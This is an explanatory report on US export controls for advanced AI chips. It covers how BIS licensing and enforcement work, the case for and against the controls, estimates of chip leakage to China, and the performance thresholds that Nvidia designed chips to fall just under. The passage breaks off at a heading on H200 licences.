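# Export controls on advanced AI chips and models, and how corporate self-disclosure affects their enforcement

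## How US export controls work and who enforces them

Export controls are laws that limit what people may ship, sell or reveal to foreigners. Governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are dual-use because the same processors can train a customer-service model or a model for cyber-espionage or weapons design. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence, meaning government permission for a particular export, to send its most advanced chips to China. In January 2025, officials also wrote controls on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, but never enforced them and withdrew them in November 2026.

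Much of the chip trade runs through factories, warehouses and data centres outside the United States, where American officials see little. They learn much of what they know from the companies they regulate. Whether a government can enforce its rules while relying on companies for information depends heavily on who legally needs permission for what, and on what officials must prove when someone acts without it.

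### The statute and the regulations

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists several statutes that restrict exports of arms, nuclear materials, dual-use goods and other items. Chips come under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of a defence authorisation act. That statute is the main legal basis for the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the dual-use rules, grants licences and brings civil cases. The rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

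BIS can change the EAR quickly because the statute exempts it from the usual duty to invite comments first. For example, the rule that withdrew the model-weight controls took effect three days after BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, with 60 days for comments afterwards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What counts as an export

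When a company in California sends a rack of AI servers to Singapore, that is an export, which BIS defines as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". If the buyer ships the rack on to Malaysia, that is a reexport. If the Malaysian owner then passes it to another company in Kuala Lumpur, or puts it to a different use, that is a transfer within a country. Any of these steps can require a licence, so the duty to obtain one may fall on somebody who never dealt with the American seller. Servers that pass through Singapore on their way to China are legally an export to China.

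Disclosing controlled technology can also count as an export. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague has made a "deemed export" to that colleague's country.

Renting out computing power long fell outside these definitions. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not lawfully buy them. The November 2026 rule restricts some of this remote access, but not all of it.

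### When an exporter needs a licence

BIS's *Part 734* gives the regulations a very wide scope. Items "subject to the EAR" include everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods are also covered if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of their value, or more than 10% for a few heavily embargoed destinations such as Iran. For some sensitive goods, any amount of controlled US content is enough. Most covered items still need no licence for most sales. Whether a sale needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

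One chip can illustrate all four. Take an Nvidia data-centre processor powerful enough to cross the performance thresholds in the rules, and apply the licence requirements in force since 19 November 2026:

- A hospital in Lyon buys it for its own research. The exporter needs no licence.
- The buyer is in Malaysia. The destination alone triggers the requirement, because BIS regards the country as a diversion risk, though there is an exclusion for companies with US headquarters.
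- The buyer is in Lyon but its ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen. The exporter needs a licence because of who the user is.
- The buyer is a French data centre that will sell a large volume of computing to a Chinese AI company. Here the end use triggers the requirement, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

A seller can find the type of chip on a data sheet and the destination on a shipping order. The end use and end user are harder to determine because the seller relies largely on what the customer discloses. BIS therefore ties many end-use and end-user controls to the seller's "knowledge", which an honest seller may lack if the buyer lies convincingly.

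BIS can approve an export that needs a licence, approve it with conditions or refuse it, so a licence requirement is not the same as a ban. BIS publishes the policy it will apply when reviewing applications, which ranges from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

US controls on exports to China depend largely on two lists. The first is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS usually adds Macau by name. The rules for advanced chips also cover companies located elsewhere if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country.

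The second is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US officials judge to be involved, or potentially involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled items, and often other items too. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019. The list's weakness is that BIS lists organisations by name. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) gives the example of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS listed in 2023. Inspur's American subsidiary, Aivres, reportedly kept shipping advanced chips to Chinese users in Southeast Asia.

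BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 with a rule extending the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade agreement with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them, and a finished chip can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The US can still control such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rule dates from 1959, but officials rarely used it for six decades, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews. BIS applied it to Huawei in 2020 and has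 since written versions for Russia, supercomputers and advanced chips.

The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips has two conditions. First, the chip must be of a controlled type and have a link to US technology. Either the chip is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software, or equipment essential to its production derives from US technology. Testing machines count as essential equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory contains American tools, so the technology link is easy to establish. Second, the chip must be going to a destination the rule covers, which is anywhere in the world.

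Huawei's Ascend AI processors show both the rule's reach and its limits. A Chinese company designed them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made some of them in Taiwan, and no American firm sold the finished product. Making the chips for Huawei still required a US licence because TSMC's plants depend on US equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei got around this requirement by having other design firms place the orders. TSMC apparently did not know that Huawei was the real customer. BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had probably developed the Ascend chips in violation of US controls.

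### Civil and criminal cases

An unlicensed shipment can lead to a civil case, a criminal case or both. BIS brings the civil cases and does not have to prove intent, except for offences such as evasion whose definition includes a state of mind. A company that ships without a required licence because it misread the rules is therefore still liable for a violation.

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the maximum civil fine per violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. For expensive equipment, twice the transaction value is the higher limit. In February 2026, the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for 56 unlawful reexports worth about $126 million. Under the fixed amount alone, the maximum for 56 violations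 would have been roughly $21 million.

BIS can also revoke a company's licences or deny its export privileges, which may do more harm than a fine. A denial order also forbids everyone else to take part in exports with that company, and could ruin a business that depends on American components. In urgent cases, BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company.

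The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases, which are much harder to prove. Prosecutors must show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning that they knew their conduct was unlawful. The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A convicted exporter also forfeits the proceeds and may lose its export privileges for up to ten years.

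Whether a violation was a mistake or a crime therefore often depends on what particular employees understood at the time, and the best evidence of that tends to be in the company's own emails. The same facts can also lead to different criminal and administrative outcomes. In June 2026, prosecutors declined to charge the German firm Bosch, which maintained that its unlicensed sales to Huawei were unintentional, but BIS fined it.

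### Who does what

BIS employs its own investigators, who have much the same powers as other federal agents. Under the U.S. Code, they can subpoena records, search and seize goods, carry firearms, make arrests, and set up companies as cover for undercover work. BIS officials also carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an item is where it should be and that its owner is using it as declared. Visits abroad depend in practice on the host government's cooperation, and BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China.

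BIS cannot prosecute. The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) decides whether to bring criminal export cases and handles them with the federal prosecutors in each district. The FBI investigates alongside BIS and contributes counterintelligence work, which is useful when a foreign government may be involved in a purchase. Customs officers check outgoing cargo against the exporter's declaration and can hold it at the port. They are well placed to catch a mislabelled crate leaving Los Angeles, but they can't inspect one flying from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur, even though the foreign direct product rule may make that shipment just as illegal.

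### Who can see where a chip goes

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and each sees a different stretch of the route.

A chip's designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, knows its direct customers and roughly how many chips each one buys. But it sells much of its output through partners and relies on their reports to know where those chips go. The foundry that makes the chip, usually TSMC, knows the design in detail and which firm ordered it, but the Ascend case suggests that this may reveal little about who is paying. BIS has responded by requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise.

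The server maker comes next. It builds the chips into machines and has a delivery address for each order. Supermicro and Lenovo both build servers with Nvidia's chips and also act as resellers. The Congressional Research Service notes that resellers commonly hold stocks well above current sales as a hedge against shortages. This is ordinary business, but it makes it harder to match a particular chip to its final buyer. Some employees at Supermicro and Lenovo reportedly used their position to help Chinese firms obtain restricted chips, so the people best placed to notice a diversion may be the ones arranging it. An independent distributor, where there is one, adds another layer of paperwork between the maker and the user.

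The data centre operator knows where the chips are, who rents them and how much computing each tenant uses, though it may not know who owns a tenant that is a shell company. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based operator and Nvidia partner, reportedly supplied $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that served Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Only the final cloud customer knows for certain what the chips are used for.

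The firms at the top of the supply chain are the easiest for American officials to reach, but they tend to know the least about the final use. Firms at the bottom tend to know the most about it and have the least reason to share what they know. Licensing would give officials some of this information, because an applicant has to name the buyer and the purpose. The Congressional Research Service observes that BIS arguably lacks that information about global sales when no licence is required.

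Anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence or order must tell it immediately if a material fact changes. But a company that never applied for a licence may have no such statement to correct, so for violations of that kind officials depend heavily on voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation before the authorities learn of it by other means. The company sends the report to BIS, to NSD if the conduct may have been criminal, or to both, hoping for a lighter penalty or none. Officials rely on these reports because the shipping records, customer files and emails showing what employees knew are mostly in private hands, often abroad. Without a tip or a lucky inspection, investigators may not know there is anything to subpoena.

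## Why control AI chips, and whether it slows China down

The argument for the controls starts from three claims. First, a few firms in the United States and allied countries dominate the hardest steps in making an AI chip. Second, computing power limits how capable AI can be and how widely it can be used. Third, capable AI gives a country military, intelligence and cyber advantages. If all three are true, denying China the chips should preserve an American lead.

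McGuire makes a strong version of this argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that the American lead rests only on computing power.

### Who controls the hardest steps

An advanced AI chip combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, the leading designer. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

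The United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without those restrictions, China could respond to a chip ban by making its own chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older lithography machines and print each layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. The research group Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made replacements for the advanced machines until after 2030.

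Memory currently limits China's output of AI chips more than processor manufacturing does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to make processors for Huawei in volume, which would leave high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

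Huawei has partly got around both limits. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Chinese firms also stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before the memory controls took effect. Much of China's "domestic" output in 2025 therefore consisted of foreign components packaged in China.

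Estimates of that output vary widely. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also modelled 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive scenario. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000, so the Commerce Department's forecast may have been too low by a factor of four. But Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips in 2025, and most of them were far more powerful than Huawei's.

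Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. It converts these to 880,000 "H100-equivalents" for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, using a unit based on the computing speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

The memory in those 1.5 million chips shows how far China still is from self-sufficiency:

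- About 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity.
- About 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- About 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.
- About 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026, although Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

Other Chinese designers add to the total. Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Cambricon depends on the same scarce memory and on SMIC, which produces many defective chips.

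Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so 2027 should give a better idea of what China can make by itself. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia in 2026.

The controls have a gap in packaging, the step that joins separate pieces of silicon. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which fits in more transistors without finer lithography. The controls don't cover most of the bonding machines it needs to do this. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to adopt a similar technique on a more advanced process.

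So the first claim looks sound until about 2030, as long as foreign components don't keep reaching Huawei in bulk.

### Does computing power limit what AI can do?

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's figures. Developers also need chips for experiments before a training run and for running the finished model. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead in computing becomes more valuable as AI improves. When AI systems can do research, more chips means more AI researchers, and the same chips can run AI workers for companies or the military.

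Chinese developers' experience supports the claim that chips hold them back. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper that McGuire cites. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

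Money may be a constraint too. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese AI labs, and start-ups in particular, were short of computing power because of both the export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips. Lifting the controls would help China much less if its companies could not afford the chips anyway.

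McGuire probably has the stronger argument about the largest buyers, though start-ups may well be different. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* that Beijing has a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres. Some Chinese buyers also pay several times the American price for smuggled servers.

Estimates of America's overall lead over China in computing power depend on what the estimator counts. Parrack puts it at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

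A Chinese estimate puts the gap much smaller, at about two to one. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave China 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chinese statistics on computing capacity often include ordinary servers, which may explain most of the difference between the estimates. Ownership figures also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what those companies can use.

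### Does better AI bring military and intelligence advantages?

Supporters of the controls tend to argue in general terms that AI matters to national power. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, describes AI as increasingly essential to the industrial base behind economic and military power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. These claims are plausible, but they don't establish how much a lead of a few months would help in a conflict.

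The evidence is most concrete in cybersecurity. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. A country whose model finds software flaws first can repair its own systems and break into those of others. However, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning as a sign that it is already too late to keep these abilities from malicious users, because freely downloadable models are now almost as good as the best closed ones.

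Chip controls are likely to do little to limit narrow, high-priority uses of AI, because a government that is short of chips can still supply its armed forces and intelligence services first. Running a good model for several thousand analysts takes a tiny fraction of a large country's chip supply. The controls should do more to limit uses that need AI in enormous quantities, such as searching most of the world's important software for flaws or automating much of a wartime economy.

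### The case against the controls

Many critics think the controls are strengthening the industry they were supposed to hold back. If Chinese labs could buy Nvidia's chips freely, few would put up with Huawei's. The controls give Huawei a protected market, and the revenue and experience that come with it. In December 2025, the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, partly out of concern about Huawei's rise.

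Some evidence supports the critics. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. A data centre in Zhengzhou now houses what Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, calls China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to compete more and more fiercely with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

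The protected market may help Huawei most in software. Nvidia's software is better partly because leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and expose faults, which Nvidia then fixes. Epoch AI, which is generally sceptical that Huawei can catch up, thinks the controls could start a similar cycle in China by pushing more work onto Huawei's chips. The cycle has barely begun, and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

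Supporters reply that more customers won't help Huawei much if it can't make more chips. Its production is limited by memory and machinery, and the controls cover both. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's yearly output of computing power. This argument is good for the next few years but weaker over 10 or 20, because profits from a protected market can pay for better memory, stacked chips and eventually Chinese lithography machines. People who expect the decisive advances in AI before 2030 therefore have more reason to favour the controls than people who expect a long competition.

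Critics also worry that the controls reduce American companies' revenue, which pays for research into the next generation of chips. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. But McGuire points out that Nvidia can barely meet American demand. When chips are this scarce, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy usually goes to another customer, so Nvidia loses little. If AI spending fell sharply and Nvidia had chips left over, the controls would cost it revenue.

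Another worry is that buyers in other countries will turn to Chinese suppliers, especially if they fear that Washington might cut them off too. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, argues that the United States should sell its computing power widely, just not to China. Huawei also has few chips to spare. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. By his estimate, the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates had half the computing power of all the chips Huawei made that year. The worry has grown since November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for places such as Malaysia. Whether buyers there look elsewhere may depend on how quickly BIS approves their applications.

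The last major objection is that a chip shortage matters less if better methods let labs train strong models with fewer chips. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers and companies as more interested in efficient models and widespread adoption than in a single race to build the most powerful system.

The usual reply is that efficient methods help everyone. If a technique halves the computing power needed for training, an American lab with nine times as many chips as a Chinese lab can still train nine times as much. That protects the American lead, but it doesn't keep any particular ability out of China's reach. If finding software flaws takes a certain amount of computing power this year, it will take less next year, and at some point China will have enough. The controls can therefore delay China from gaining such an ability, but probably not for long.

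Some critics accept that the controls work but think Washington relies on them too much. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written when the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, grants that such measures might buy time. It argues that the United States also needs to keep foreign talent, expand education and invest in research, which supporters of the controls can also accept.

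### How far behind are Chinese models?

If the controls work, Chinese models should trail American ones, and they do, but not by much. Most measurements of the gap use "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, because China's leading labs publish many of their models this way.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed American model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

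Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested two slightly older Chinese models and found them four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

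The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare models for public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag. All these comparisons also exclude models that labs have built but not released.

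Raschka's figures suggest that the lag is a poor measure of chip supply. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi, even though Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world.

By a rough calculation, China's lag is shorter than its computing power would suggest. The calculation assumes that China has one-ninth of America's computing power, that it devotes the same share of it to its largest training run, and that the largest runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year. China would then reach any given size of run about 18 months after the United States, or about 16 months after with one-seventh of the computing power. The measured lags are mostly between three and ten months, so something is offsetting China's disadvantage in computing power.

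One explanation is that the controls are failing. Chinese labs may get enough smuggled, rented and domestic chips to train almost any model they like. In that case, the United States is annoying its trading partners and giving up sales to gain a few months.

The other explanation is that the controls limit the scale of Chinese AI more than its quality. Training one excellent model takes only part of a country's chips. A Chinese lab can concentrate its supply on a single run, avoid American labs' mistakes by reading published research, and learn from the outputs of American models. Afterwards it may have too few chips to try out many new ideas or serve many customers. Benchmarks don't measure this limit, because they test how well one copy of a model answers questions. If the United States could run nine million copies of an AI engineer and China one million copies of an equally good one,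 benchmarks would show no lag.

Several kinds of data would help to decide between these explanations:

- **Training records.** These would show how many chips went into each leading Chinese model, and which kind. If Chinese runs are as large as American ones, the controls are failing. If they are much smaller, better methods or copying explain the short lag.
- **Usage.** Low usage limits, long queues and high prices for Chinese AI services would suggest that companies lack the chips to run their models.
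- **Chip prices.** If controlled chips were easy to get in China, they would cost about the same there as in America.
- **Changes after a shock.** The foreign memory stockpile is running out, and BIS restricted some remote access to chips in November 2026. If chips are the constraint, the lag should widen in 2027 or 2028.

There is little public information about training runs, and it's too early to judge the recent shocks. The price evidence is better and suggests that the controls do limit scale. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that sellers in Shenzhen openly offer servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. These offers show that the controls are imperfect, but nobody would pay such a markup if the controls had failed completely. In the same month,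 Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Chinese companies were running short of Nvidia chips, both those they could rent abroad and those they could lawfully buy.

Demand in China also seems likely to outpace supply. The China Telecom Research Institute predicts that the country's use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, will grow about 350-fold between 2026 and 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output grows roughly 14- to 20-fold over the same period. Chips from other suppliers and more efficient models will close some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

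Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. The speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of about $20,000, may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Huawei can't make many of these chips.

### How much does leakage matter?

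China makes so little computing power itself that even a small leak from Nvidia's much larger output adds a lot to its supply. By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, 1% of Nvidia's output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Huawei's production. A leak of just under 4% would match Huawei's entire production and so double China's supply.

The table below shows how the benefit of the controls shrinks as more chips leak. Its last column assumes that, without controls, China would buy 20% of Nvidia's output, the lower end of China's former share of Nvidia's revenue.

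| Share of Nvidia's output diverted to China | China's new supply (million H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output elsewhere, relative to China's supply | Share of the denied computing power that China still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 26 to 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 21 to 1 | 95% |
| 4% | 1.8 | 12 to 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 6.5 to 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 5.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 0% |

The last two columns show that with a 4% leak, the controls still keep four-fifths of the denied computing power out of China, but the American advantage falls by more than half. The first few per cent reduce the ratio the most, so catching a small leak is worth more than you would expect from the number of chips involved.

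Leakage can also be measured in time. The largest training runs double in size about every six months. If Chinese labs scaled up their training runs in proportion to their chip supply, a leak that doubled that supply would advance them by about six months. Most estimates of their current lag are no longer than that.

These figures are approximate. They cover one year's production from two companies and leave out licensed sales, rented chips and China's other chipmakers. They may also understate the value of a smuggled chip. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100 in practice, although the two chips' specifications are much closer.

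Who ends up with the chips also matters. The largest data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 Nvidia H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A leak of 1.2% of Nvidia's 2026 output would be enough to build another. A single company with that many chips could attempt a very large training run, whereas hundreds of small buyers with the same number between them would mostly use them to run existing models.

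## Which chips need a licence

Whether an AI chip needs a licence for export to China depends mainly on how fast it can calculate, which a seller can work out from the chip's specifications. BIS has tightened the limits several times since 2022, often after Nvidia designed a chip that fell just below them. Since January 2026, BIS has licensed some chips far above the limits. A powerful American chip in a Chinese data centre may therefore be legal, depending on the model, the buyer and the date of the sale.

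### The performance test

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and each such step counts as two operations.

Multiplying by the bit length puts arithmetic at different bit lengths on one scale. Many AI chips can handle twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, so the product is the same for both. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set the present thresholds for processors, gives the example of a chip with a TPP of 4,800, which could perform 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

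Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. BIS ignores the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could run them side by side. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives a density of about 19.4.

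The controls cover a data-centre chip if it meets any of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The first two tests define an upper tier of chips, and the last two define a lower tier. A BIS exception can let sellers export lower-tier data-centre chips without a licence if they notify BIS first. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming PCs, are controlled only if their TPP reaches 4,800.

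The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold in the first test. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. That is still above 1,600, so the H20 falls outside the last test only if its density is below 3.2, which requires a die larger than 740 square millimetres. The H20 reportedly uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 with much of the circuitry switched off, which would give it a density of about 2.9. The disabled circuits still count towards the die's area, so they lower the chip's density and help keep it outside the controls.

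### Chips built to fit under the limits

The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip in China, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its connections to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, an H100 with slower connections. Slower connections hinder training when thousands of chips work together, but the H800 kept the H100's full calculating speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

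In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about connections and added performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then designed three more data-centre chips for China. By their reported specifications, each fell just below a different threshold:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | The threshold it narrowly avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
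| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Nvidia did something similar with its RTX 4090 gaming card, which scored about 5,300. The Chinese version, the 4090 D, scored about 4,700.

All of these chips were legal to sell when Nvidia designed them. Any company can design a chip to stay within a limit that the government publishes as a number, though critics often call these chips loopholes. A vaguer standard would be harder to design around, but exporters would be less sure what they could sell, and BIS would find violations harder to prove.

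The H20 was the most valuable of the three because the test doesn't measure memory. An H100 calculates nearly seven times as fast as an H20, but the H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This made the H20 much better at running AI models than you would expect from its TPP.

### Memory controls and the H20 ban

In December 2024, BIS introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They cover memory with a data rate of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every kind of HBM then in production. The controls apply to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the processor's score determines whether the chip needs a licence. Huawei therefore needed a licence to buy HBM for its Ascend chips, while other Chinese companies could still buy H20s with the memory already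 inside.

The memory controls also show why BIS dislikes giving notice. It argued in 2023 that a six-month delay before the first chip rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. Chinese firms did roughly that with HBM in late 2024.

In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. BIS can impose a requirement on a particular company in this way without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

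The ban lasted three months. In July, during trade talks with China, the administration said it would grant licences for the H20. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the reversal led to few sales.

A company could ship an H20 to Shanghai without a licence in March 2025 but needed one to ship the same chip in May. Investigators who find H20s in China therefore need to know when the chips were shipped before they can tell whether anyone broke the law.

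### Licences for the H200

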